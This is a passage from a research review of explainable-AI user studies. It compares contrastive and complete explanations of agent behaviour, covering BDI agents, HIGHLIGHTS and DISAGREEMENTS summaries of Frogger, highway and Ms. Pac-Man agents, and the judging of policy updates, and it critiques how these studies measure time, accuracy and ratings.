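None of the answers in the 2026 study included preferences, although earlier research suggests that people value them. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to rank five explanations of why a phone assistant had bought a bus ticket. Including a preference multiplied the odds of a higher ranking by about 11. The favourite explanation combined preferences with beliefs and was longer than two of the other four. They concluded that their findings did not support limiting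 explanations to a single element, but four of the six contrastive answers in the 2026 study had only one.

### Trust, understanding and confidence

Participants rated their trust in each agent from 1 to 5 after its third scenario. The median for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive answers and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, respectively. Participants also rated their understanding of each decision and said whether the agent had done what it should.

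Winikoff used the Holm correction only for comparisons between pairs of groups within a scenario and did not correct for testing six scenarios separately. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then relaxes the threshold for each larger p-value. The last column of the next table is this report's own calculation, which applies the correction across the six scenarios or, for trust, across the two agents.

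| Result | p | Significant after wider correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive answer preferred, scenarios 1 and 2 | 0.002, 0.0001 | Both |
| Full answer preferred, scenarios 3 and 4 | 0.004, 0.00001 | Both |
| More trust with contrastive than full, robot and drone | 0.009, 0.042 | Both |
| Higher self-rated understanding with contrastive than full, scenario 2 | 0.041 | No |
| More confidence in correctness with contrastive than full, scenarios 1 and 2 | 0.005, 0.040 | Scenario 1 only |
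| Less confidence in correctness with full than with none, scenarios 3 and 4 | 0.010, 0.012 | Neither |

The most reliable results are the preferences, some of which favoured full answers and others contrastive ones. The evidence on understanding is very weak, because only one of six differences was significant, and it would not remain so after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. With about 35 people per group, an effect had to be fairly large, roughly 0.7 standard deviations, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

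Participants' ratings of the answers' quality did not differ significantly in any scenario, and neither did their judgments of whether the answers gave too little, about the right amount or too much detail. This counts somewhat against Winikoff's suggestion that full answers may have lowered trust by being too long or complex.

A mistake in the full answers may also have contributed to the result for trust in the drone. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full answers gave its task as guiding the responder. The contrastive answers left out the task, so they did not contain the mistake. Participants rated their trust in the drone soon after reading these answers, and the mistake may have made the drone seem less reliable to the group with full answers.

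The agents in this study always acted sensibly, so higher trust was appropriate, but it isn't evidence that people understood them better. In the maze experiment, where participants had to use the explanations, complete explanations did better unless they were longer than the contrastive ones.

### No explanation did as well as a full one

Neither full nor contrastive answers produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read full answers were less confident that the agent had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. That difference is not significant under the wider Holm correction, but it would be under the more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method used in the maze experiment.

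The paper gives inconsistent medians for trust with full answers. One passage reports 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, while a later one reports the reverse, so one of them probably swaps the two agents. In the later passage, the medians without an explanation are 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Whichever passage is right, median trust was higher with no explanation than with a full one. But the difference was not significant, so the claim in the paper's discussion that full explanations reduced trust is too strong.

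The scenario descriptions already contained reasons that the group without explanations could use. Participants in scenario 2 had read that there was no mixer, which was the entire contrastive answer. Those in scenario 3 knew that the first side of the pancake was ready and that the robot had a spatula. The explanations therefore had little to add, so the study was a poor test of whether explanations help at all.

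### When the foil is not what the user expected

Winikoff attributes the split in preferences to some contrastive answers using a foil people hadn't considered. In scenario 3, the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be ready, so the software removed that reason, leaving only "I have a spatula". A reader who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, instead of waiting, would have needed the missing reason.

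Scenario 4, which he does not discuss, fits this account even better. The drone had agreed to guide a responder but flew towards a charging station because its battery was low. The foil was to charge the battery. A low battery is a reason both for flying to the station and for charging, so the contrastive answer omitted it and explained only that the drone was not yet at the station. Most readers would probably have wondered why it wasn't guiding the responder. The preference for the full answer was clearest here, even though the contrastive answer named its foil, so naming a foil is not enough if the reader isn't interested in it.

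Scenario 1 is harder to explain this way. The contrastive answer was that all the ingredients were at home, which suggests a foil such as going shopping. Few people would expect a robot to go shopping for ingredients it already has at home, yet participants preferred the contrastive answer. This may have been less because of the foil than because the full answer was repetitive, with separate clauses for not having collected the ingredients and not having collected everything needed.

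Winikoff did not ask participants what they had expected, so his account is untested. A direct test would first record each person's expectation and then vary whether the foil matched it. Buçinca and colleagues came close with exercise advice, but nobody appears to have tried it with planning agents.

He advises having users name the foil themselves. Davies and Esfandiari's software in *Ex-Plan* requires this. It compares the plan an agent followed with one that would have produced the foil, then searches the agent's log for the event that ruled the foil out. If a household robot orders a beer instead of fetching one, the explanation identifies the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge. They say Winikoff's filter would reduce four factors to the single belief that no beer was available. They did not test either answer with users, and they acknowledge that users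 may not know which alternatives the agent had.

Software could also guess the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the 15 stories from their study of why-questions, with three possible foils for each. Llama-3.1-70B most often chose the same foil as most people in 12 stories, and GPT-5.2 did so in 10. Two smaller models did so in 6 and 5, about as many as expected from random guessing. Even the best model would have answered the wrong question in a fifth of the stories, though all four are now old and newer ones may do better.

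## Explanations that show where two policies differ

Contrastive explanations have helped people most when they judge which of two policies is better. In one experiment with the game Frogger, people picked the stronger player more often after watching moments where the two players acted differently than after watching separate highlights of each. In another experiment, people who had corrected an agent were better at rejecting harmful updates when they saw the old and new versions in a situation where the two versions' scores differed most. These results are compatible with the maze experiment, because an explanation that shows a difference is suited to a question about that difference.

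### Highlights of a single agent

When a policy is too complicated for a readable tree, people can watch short clips of the agent instead. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a way of choosing those clips. Their software scores the importance of each state by how much the agent stands to lose there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

As before, Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects from action a in state s. If the agent's options are worth 50, 48 and 47, the choice hardly matters and the importance is 3. If the third option instead leads into a ghost and is worth −100, the importance is 150. The software runs the agent many times, keeps the five most important states and cuts a clip around each.

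Amir and Amir had 40 people choose between Ms. Pac-Man agents of differing skill. People picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were particularly misleading, apparently because the best agent took risks early and looked reckless. HIGHLIGHTS is therefore a reasonable baseline for newer methods.

However, the software summarizes each agent without reference to any other. Two good agents may treat the same moments as important and act identically in them, so their videos look similar even if the agents differ elsewhere. If the videos show different situations, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the other's situations.

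Narayanan and colleagues call such summaries "complete", presumably because each one shows only one policy. But the five clips in a HIGHLIGHTS video leave out most states, so the video is not a complete explanation in the sense used in the maze experiment.

### Clips that begin with a disagreement

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) proposed DISAGREEMENTS, a method that makes one summary of two agents. It looks for states where the agents choose different actions, π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s). A contrastive tree names an action, instead of "same as contrast", under the same condition.

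One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the software checks what the other agent, the disagreer, would do. When their actions differ, the disagreer takes its own action and plays on for a few steps (five in Frogger). The software records where the disagreer ends up, then resets the game to the point of disagreement, and the leader continues. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

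This usually produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the software ranks them by where the two continuations end. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since two agents may use different scales. The value V of a state is the sum of both agents' ratings of it, and the importance of a disagreement is the gap between the two final states:

$$\text{Im} = \left| V(s_{\text{leader}}) - V(s_{\text{disagreer}}) \right|$$

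Here are three invented cases. In each sum, the leader's rating comes first.

| Case | Value of leader's final state | Value of disagreer's final state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents rate the leader's result higher | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Both continuations end in the same state | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0 |
| Each agent rates its own result higher | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 | 0 |

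Amitai and Amir compare what happens after two policies choose different actions, not just the actions themselves, because some disagreements soon stop mattering. For example, if two cars pass a slower vehicle on opposite sides, the choice of side makes no difference a few seconds later.

The third case is a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. When two agents want different things, their ratings can cancel out, so that a disagreement that reveals their priorities drops to the bottom of the ranking. The formula is better suited to finding the more skilled of two agents with the same goal.

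The finished video shows both agents on the screen in the five highest-ranked disagreements that don't overlap too much. Amitai and colleagues later applied a similar idea to a single agent in their highway videos. They compared the agent's choice with its own second choice, so they could start a clip in any state, whereas DISAGREEMENTS needs a state where two agents disagree.

### Picking the better Frogger player

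In Frogger, a frog must cross a busy road and then jump on logs to cross a river. Amitai and Amir trained an expert, a mid-range agent with half as much training, and an agent with poorer perception of incoming cars. All three played reasonably well. They recruited 74 people on Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one kind of summary. Participants watched videos of every pair of agents and chose the better player, earning ten cents for each correct choice.

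| Pair | Average game scores | Advantage of DISAGREEMENTS in correct choices | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and limited vision | 110,000 and 55,000 | 49 points | 0.000016 |
| Expert and mid-range | 110,000 and 50,000 | 49 points | 0.000017 |
| Limited vision and mid-range | 55,000 and 50,000 | 24 points | 0.018 |

The third column gives differences in percentage points, calculated for this report from the rank-biserial correlations in Amitai and Amir's paper (0.488, 0.486 and 0.244). When every answer is either right or wrong, this correlation equals the difference between the two groups' success rates.

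These are the largest differences in any experiment covered so far, but one unlucky clip may account for part of them. The expert's HIGHLIGHTS video showed the frog leaping back and forth between logs. Some participants took this as a sign of a poor player, and one wrote that the expert "seems very indecisive". Both pairs with a 49-point difference included the expert. The difference was half as large in the pair without the expert, although those two agents were also close in skill and so harder to tell apart with any video.

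The DISAGREEMENTS group also saw each agent in ten clips, while the HIGHLIGHTS group saw each in five. Both groups watched two videos of five clips, but each HIGHLIGHTS video showed one agent and each DISAGREEMENTS video showed both, with the roles of leader and disagreer reversed in the second. The researchers also slowed the DISAGREEMENTS videos to make two agents easier to follow. Everyone could pause and replay, which makes the slower speed less important but doesn't make up for the missing clips. A stricter comparison would have given the HIGHLIGHTS group ten clips per agent.

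Participants did not seem to notice how much the contrast helped. Neither their satisfaction with the summaries nor their confidence in their choices differed significantly between the groups.

### Telling highway drivers apart

In the second experiment, participants compared agents' priorities rather than their skill. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to drive on a simulated highway. ClearLane earned reward for speed and for distance from the car ahead, SocialDistance for distance from several nearby cars, and FastRight for speed and for using the right-most lane. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary in random order. For each of two pairs of agents, they answered two questions about which agent showed more of a given trait.

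People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS when they compared FastRight with SocialDistance (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of this difference to one question on which people who saw HIGHLIGHTS did badly. Every clip in the HIGHLIGHTS video of SocialDistance happened to show it in the right-most lane, which made it seem to prefer that lane, as FastRight does.

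On the first question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Some of the clips showed ClearLane with no vehicles in its lane, so it could drive faster than FastRight and appeared to give less priority to keeping its distance. These clips were accurate, but they couldn't show ClearLane keeping its distance because there was no vehicle to keep it from.

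The ranking formula may have made such clips more likely. These agents had different goals, so the disagreements that best revealed their priorities were also those in which their ratings could cancel out. This explanation is untested. Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behaviour. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 45 people and four questions, one of which favoured HIGHLIGHTS.

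Most participants said the two methods were equally beneficial. Among those with a preference, more found DISAGREEMENTS helpful and free of irrelevant material, but more found HIGHLIGHTS pleasing to watch.

### Judging whether an update helped

A similar problem arises whenever developers or users retrain an agent, because someone must then choose between the two versions. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this choice with people who had caused the update themselves.

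The agent moved around a board, a grid containing coloured balls, lava and a goal. A blue ball added 4 points and a green one 2, while a red ball subtracted 2, lava 3 and every step 0.1. Participants learned these values and played the game themselves before giving five rounds of feedback. In each round, they watched the agent on one board, went back over its moves and marked what it should have done instead.

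The software used these corrections to choose among six policies rather than to train the agent further. The researchers had trained the policies in advance, each with a different set of preferences. After each round, the software proposed whichever policy close to the current one matched the most corrections so far. This rule can easily propose a worse policy, because it counts every correction equally and ignores what the policy does in states nobody corrected. For example, a policy that fixes three clumsy turns would score well even if it walks into lava on another board.

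Participants then saw one of four things, depending on their group, and all but the control group decided whether to keep the update.

| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A notice that the agent had changed |
| Same board | 62 | Old and new policies on the board they had corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Old and new policies on a randomly chosen board |
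| Largest difference | 73 | Old and new policies on the board where their scores differed most |

The researchers recruited 308 people on Prolific and analysed data from 280, leaving out those who made no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They scored each decision separately on whether the chosen policy was better on the corrected board and whether it was better on average across a fixed set of 18 boards.

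Across the 18 boards, people in the largest-difference group chose the better policy significantly more often than people in every other group. Their advantage over the same-board group came mainly from updates that had made the agent worse.

| Type of decision | Same board | Largest difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update made the agent worse overall, scored on 18 boards | 42.0% (29 of 69) | 72.7% (56 of 77) | 0.0002 |
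| Update helped, scored on the corrected board | 89.8% (132 of 147) | 77.7% (129 of 166) | 0.004 |

The counts are new calculations from the published percentages and test statistics. By these counts, the most important result is based on about one harmful update per person. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 31-point difference would be roughly 15 to 46 points. Some people must have made more than one judgment, so the true uncertainty is probably a little greater, but an advantage this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

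The largest-difference group had only a small advantage for overall improvements. The two groups did not differ reliably for updates that did harm on the corrected board itself.

The control group made no choices, because the software adopted every update automatically. Its "correct" decisions are just the updates that happened to help, which were 74% on the corrected board and 65% across all 18. Comparing another group with the control group therefore shows only whether that group did better than accepting every update.

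### One decision and two standards

Solomon and colleagues attribute the same-board group's low score partly to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps. Participants may well have assumed this, even though the instructions warned them that updates could make the agent worse, but much of the result has a simpler explanation.

Each person made one decision per update, and the researchers scored it against both standards. The control group's scores of 74% and 65% imply that the correct decision differed between the two standards for at least 9% of updates. The software had picked each update to match the corrections, including those from that board, so an update that was bad overall could still look good there. A person who saw a real improvement in the replay and kept the update would have judged the evidence correctly but chosen the worse policy.

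The 42% may therefore reflect the information people were given more than their ability to judge. The random-board group helps to separate these explanations, since its members also saw the policies in a new situation. They did significantly worse than the largest-difference group (p < 0.0001), so a new situation alone was not enough, perhaps because two policies can do almost the same thing on a random board.

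The software found the largest difference by running both policies and comparing their scores under the true point values, which already provided enough information to determine which policy was better. In a real application with a reliable score, the software could simply show the user which policy is better. But people give feedback largely because such a score is hard to write down. DISAGREEMENTS does not need such a score because it uses the agents' own Q-values, though these can be wrong, particularly when an agent has had little training. How well the 2025 method would work with an imperfect score is an open question.

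The better choices led to better agents. After five rounds, the final agent averaged 9.77 points across the 18 boards in the largest-difference group, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. Participants then chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. People in the largest-difference group were the most willing to let the agent play, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the random-board group (p = 0.02, one-sided test). It was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who didn't, which suggests that their trust was better founded.

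Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw demonstrations, averaging 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the largest difference and 4.61 for a random board. On the item about seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, people rated the same board significantly higher than either alternative. That is reasonable, since the replay showed what their corrections had changed, though not whether the change was good on other boards.

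### Why the better form depends on the task

Participants in the maze experiment needed to know Bob's action even when it matched Alice's. But states in which two agents act the same way don't help someone choose between them.

A standard result in reinforcement learning, the performance difference lemma, makes this exact. Take an old policy π and a new policy π′, both deterministic and starting from the same state. The difference in their expected total reward V is

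$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left( Q^{\pi}(s_t, \pi'(s_t)) - Q^{\pi}(s_t, \pi(s_t)) \right)\right]$$

where γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Each term compares the two policies' actions in a state that the new policy reaches. If the actions are the same, the term is zero. An explanation that leaves out every state of agreement therefore loses nothing that bears directly on which policy is better. On the 20 by 20 grid, agent A differs from the contrast policy on 80 squares. Only those 80 can make A better or worse, whereas a prediction question could be about any of the 400.

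The expected value in the formula weights each difference by how often the new policy meets it, while DISAGREEMENTS ranks clips by the size of the difference alone. A clip of a dramatic failure in a situation that almost never arises could therefore put people off the better agent. Amir and Amir saw a related problem in 2018, when participants justified their choices by citing single events. They recommended that summaries convey how likely each situation is.

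Memory also matters. In both comparison experiments, the demonstrations showed the two policies together on screen, so participants didn't have to learn one in advance or work out what "same as" meant. Narayanan and colleagues point to the same differences between their experiment and the Frogger one. Their participants predicted behaviour, and the contrast policy was already familiar to them rather than a rival candidate.

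This account fits all three experiments, but none of them tests it directly. The Frogger experiment compared contrastive explanations with separate summaries that were far from complete. In the 2025 experiment, every group that saw a demonstration saw both policies, so it tested which contrast to show, not whether contrast is better than a complete explanation. Neither paper compares how quickly people decided. The maze materials would allow a direct test. Participants could see the same complete and contrastive trees, with Alice's rule on the screen, and say on which squares Bob departs from it or whether Alice or Bob would reach a goal sooner. If the task is what matters, people using the contrastive tree should do better on those questions than people did when using it to predict Bob's next move.

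## What response time, accuracy and ratings can show

The experiments used different tasks and measures. Of those in the table, only the maze experiment compared response times. The others relied on accuracy, ratings or both.

| Study | Alternative to contrast | Task | Explanation visible during the test? | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues, maze | Complete tree | Predict the next action | Yes | Time, accuracy, ratings |
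| van der Waa and colleagues, grid | Full list of consequences | Choose the more helpful explanation | No test | Ratings |
| Madumal and colleagues, StarCraft II | One-variable statements, or clips only | Predict the next action | No | Accuracy, ratings |
| Amitai and colleagues, highway | Reward bars, or scenes only | Judge an agent's priorities | Yes | Accuracy, ratings |
| Buçinca and colleagues, exercise advice | One-sided explanation, or none | Recommend an exercise | Not in the final questions | Accuracy, ratings |
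| *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* | Full answer, or none | Rate agents and answers | No test | Ratings |
| Amitai and Amir, Frogger | Separate highlights | Choose the better player | Yes | Accuracy, ratings |
| Solomon and colleagues, board game | Other demonstrations, or none | Keep or reject an update | Shown before the choice | Accuracy, ratings |

Amitai and Amir did keep track of time, but only to remove participants who finished too quickly to have watched the videos properly.

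### Response time

People told to put accuracy first, as in the maze experiment, tend to take longer when a question requires more effort. Small differences in accuracy are also very hard to detect when most answers are right. By a standard calculation, an experiment with separate groups would need about 430 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 90% to 95%, and the maze experiment was much smaller. Response times are more sensitive here because they can differ even when every answer is correct.

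Response time covers several activities. In the maze, it included finding Bob on the map, searching the tree, recalling Alice's rule and checking the answer before submitting it. Using the explanation requires searching and recall, while time spent checking depends largely on how cautious a person is. Experimenters could estimate recall time by displaying Alice's rule beside the tree for half of the contrastive questions and measuring how much faster, if at all, people answered them.

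Average response times also depend on whether wrong answers are included. Narayanan and colleagues included them, while Lage and colleagues analysed only correct answers. A wrong answer may be a quick guess or come after a long effort, so including wrong answers makes the average harder to interpret. Excluding them removes some of the people who found the explanation hardest, which can make a difficult explanation look faster than it was. In one maze condition, 28% of the answers with contrastive trees were wrong, so it would have been useful to report the times both with and without them.

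In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare ways of testing whether explanations help people do something. They describe response time as easy to measure but very noisy, and not necessarily correlated with effectiveness when people and agents work as a team. They recommend recording it alongside a main measure such as action prediction, and checking whether people take longer over correct answers than incorrect ones.

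Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. For each question, participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, then chose the agent's goal from the four. All 100 participants answered four questions with each of four types of explanation.

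For one type of explanation, a sentence giving the agent's next action, correct answers took longer than incorrect ones (p = 0.029). Towers and colleagues suggest that people used the extra time to imagine how the action might serve each goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The other three types showed no significant difference, and this result would not be significant after correction for four tests. The test also treated answers as independent, although each person gave four.

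The relation between people's total time and their overall accuracy is stronger evidence. Towers and colleagues call the correlation of 0.325 weak and say that people who thought longer were not significantly more accurate. But with 100 people, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.001. Slower participants tended to get more answers right, although time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Some of the fastest participants may have rushed, since the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. Either way, a longer time was not a sign of a worse explanation.

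#### When people give up

Response times can also mislead if some participants never finish. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) compared PolicyExplainer, a program that uses diagrams to answer questions about an agent, with an earlier method that answers in text. Ten graduate students used both, and the timer stopped when a participant reported understanding the explanation.

| Question about the agent | PolicyExplainer | Text |
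|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Why not another action? | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| When does it take this action? | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |

Based on these averages, PolicyExplainer seems better for the first two questions and neither method seems better for the third. But participants gave up on some of the text explanations for all three kinds of question, and Mishra and colleagues warn that this skewed the text times.

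Suppose five people would need 40, 50, 60, 120 and 150 seconds to understand an explanation, an average of 84 seconds. If the last two give up and the researchers average only the completed trials, the result is 50 seconds. The explanation looks faster because the average leaves out the people who would have taken longest. A fairer analysis would report how many people gave up and treat the time each of them spent before quitting as the minimum they would have needed.

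The timer in this experiment also measured how long people took to feel that they understood. Nobody had to answer a question about the agent, so a confusing explanation that seemed clear would have scored well.

#### Better answers in the same time

Comparing only response times can miss a gain in accuracy. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, 20 people answered questions about teams of agents using two kinds of summary. One showed a separate flowchart for each agent, and the other showed which agents did each task together and which tasks had to come first. People answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the joint summary and 3.1 with the separate flowcharts. Response times were comparable, although the paper gives no figures for them.

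People gave 37% more correct answers in roughly the same time. With the separate flowcharts, they had to work out for themselves how the agents cooperated, and many apparently got this wrong without taking noticeably longer. Extra time can't make up for missing or misleading information, whereas in the maze anyone who followed the tree carefully reached the right answer.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) treated the time people spent on an explanation as a sign of cognitive burden. An explanation that combined contrast with a selection of only the most critical states took much less time than a baseline, but it did not increase understanding, although the researchers had expected it to. They concluded that contrast improved understanding while selection reduced it. An explanation that leaves more out is usually quicker to read, so shorter reading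 times are hard to interpret without a test of what people learned.

### Accuracy with the explanation in view

A participant could have answered every maze question correctly while learning almost nothing about Bob's policy, because each question required following only one path through a tree that stayed on the screen. The questions are a reasonable test of how well people can use a tree for reference, and an operator with the tree on a second monitor may only need to do that.

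Gyevnar and Towers point out that action prediction also works poorly for explanations that contain the next action, because the explanation gives away the answer. The maze trees come close to doing this, particularly the complete ones, in which every path ends at the answer.

Knowing an agent's next action may tell people little else about the agent. In the goal-identification results, people who read a sentence stating the next action chose the right goal only 28.7% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With a video of the agent's decisions in a similar situation during its training, the figure was 53.0%. Ranking these explanations by action prediction could easily have put the sentence first, because almost anyone who read it would pass a next-action test.

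There are several ways to test knowledge of a policy more directly:

- **Prediction after the explanation is gone.** In the maze, people could study Bob's tree, then predict his moves from memory, as people did in the StarCraft II experiment. Contrast might do better here, because a reader who knows Alice's rule has to remember only the exceptions.
- **Goal identification.** This tests whether people understand what an agent is trying to achieve over many moves. It would require trained agents, since Bob has no goal.
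- **Finding faults.** Experimenters could give an agent a known flaw, such as walking into a trap from one part of the map, and ask people to locate it. This is close to what a developer does before deploying an agent.
- **A delayed test.** Testing people again a week later would show whether they had learned something lasting, which the exercise experiment could not.

A goal-identification test measures understanding only if the explanation contains no superficial clue to the goal. One explanation in the goal-identification study predicted the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps. People who saw it recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but scored close to chance on the other three goals. Only the agent trying to lose a life received negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it.

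Gyevnar and Towers also recommend a baseline for accuracy: a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people can guess from the situation alone. The maze experiment had no such group, but this matters less than it would with trained agents, because Bob's moves were random and so harder to guess.

### Five kinds of rating

Papers sometimes treat all ratings as evidence that an explanation is good, but people may be rating quite different things.

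| Rating | What the person judges | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | How hard a question was | An easy question may still get a wrong answer |
| Satisfaction | How good the explanation seems | A pleasant explanation may leave out what matters |
| Preference | Which of two explanations is better | It doesn't show whether either one works |
| Trust | How far they would rely on the agent | Trust should be low if the agent is unreliable |
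| Self-rated understanding | How well they understand the agent | People may not notice what they have misunderstood |

Ratings of difficulty are the most closely related to response time, since both concern the effort of answering. Ratings of trust are the least related and may have little to do with the explanation. For example, Qian and colleagues measured trust in a separate task, where people rated video clips of the original agent and of an agent controlled by a readable policy. Those ratings could reflect how well each agent played, whether or not people could read its policy.

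The study of planning agents collected only ratings, but the goal-identification study also had correct answers to compare the ratings with. People rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Self-rated understanding | Correct goals |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 3.56 | 53.0% |
| Next action in words | 3.50 | 28.7% |
| Highlighted parts of the screen | 3.23 | 22.5% |
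| Forecast of rewards | 3.01 | 34.9% |

People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal about half as often with the sentence. They rated the forecast of rewards lowest, although they were second most accurate when using it.

How well people's confidence in an answer predicted its accuracy depended on the explanation. With the video, people were right 60% of the time when they felt very confident and 31% when they felt unconfident. With the next-action sentence, they were right only 21% of the time when very confident, which is no better than guessing. The sentence was easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding it for understanding the agent.

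Ratings can also depend on when people learn how accurate they were. In the multi-agent experiment, unlike in the maze experiment, people learned this before giving ratings, so a good score could have improved their opinion of the explanation. Even so, the joint summary was rated significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness, despite a large improvement in accuracy.

Fixed fees in online experiments can also bias ratings towards whatever lets participants finish sooner, as Lage and colleagues warned about the alien experiments. Someone paid $5 for 25 minutes' work earns $12 an hour, but $15 an hour if they finish in 20 minutes. Bonuses for correct answers counter this a little, but in the Frogger experiment three correct choices added only 30 cents to a $3 fee.

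### Predicting an AI's answer and making a decision

The type of task can reverse people's ratings. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task, an artificial substitute for the task of real interest, with an actual decision. Both tasks used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients.

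In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Participants with explanations saw two kinds, one showing four meals that the AI considered similar and one listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
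|---|---|---|
| Average trust with examples and ingredients | 3.55, 3.40 | 3.44, 3.68 |
| Preferred explanation | Examples, 62% | Ingredients, 63% |
| Correct when the AI made an error, with examples and ingredients | 40%, 41% | 63%, 48% |

People trusted and preferred the examples as explanations when they predicted the AI's decision, but the ingredients when they made the decision themselves. Yet when they made the decision and the AI gave bad advice, they were right significantly more often with the examples (by 15 percentage points, p = 0.01), even though they trusted the examples less. The researchers repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

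Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations in either task. The examples had an advantage only when the AI was wrong, which was on a quarter of the questions, or about three per person for each explanation. The experiments also didn't compare contrastive with complete explanations, so they can't show which of those forms a change of task would favour.

Predicting Bob's moves is much like the proxy task, which is a problem for the maze results. Nobody could answer without reading the tree, but a person supervising a real agent may accept its action without looking at the explanation. People in the proxy task rated the ingredients as more mentally demanding, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who made the decision themselves avoided this effort by following the AI.

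In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay closer attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. But these participants were mostly graduate students, while the earlier ones were online workers, so thinking aloud may not be the only reason for the difference.

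People needed extra seconds to use contrastive trees in the maze. In practice, some people might take the extra time, but others might stop consulting the tree if people tend to avoid explanations that take effort. An experiment could test this by having participants approve or block an agent's moves, with the tree hidden until they choose to open it. Researchers could record how often people open each kind of tree and how many bad moves they block.
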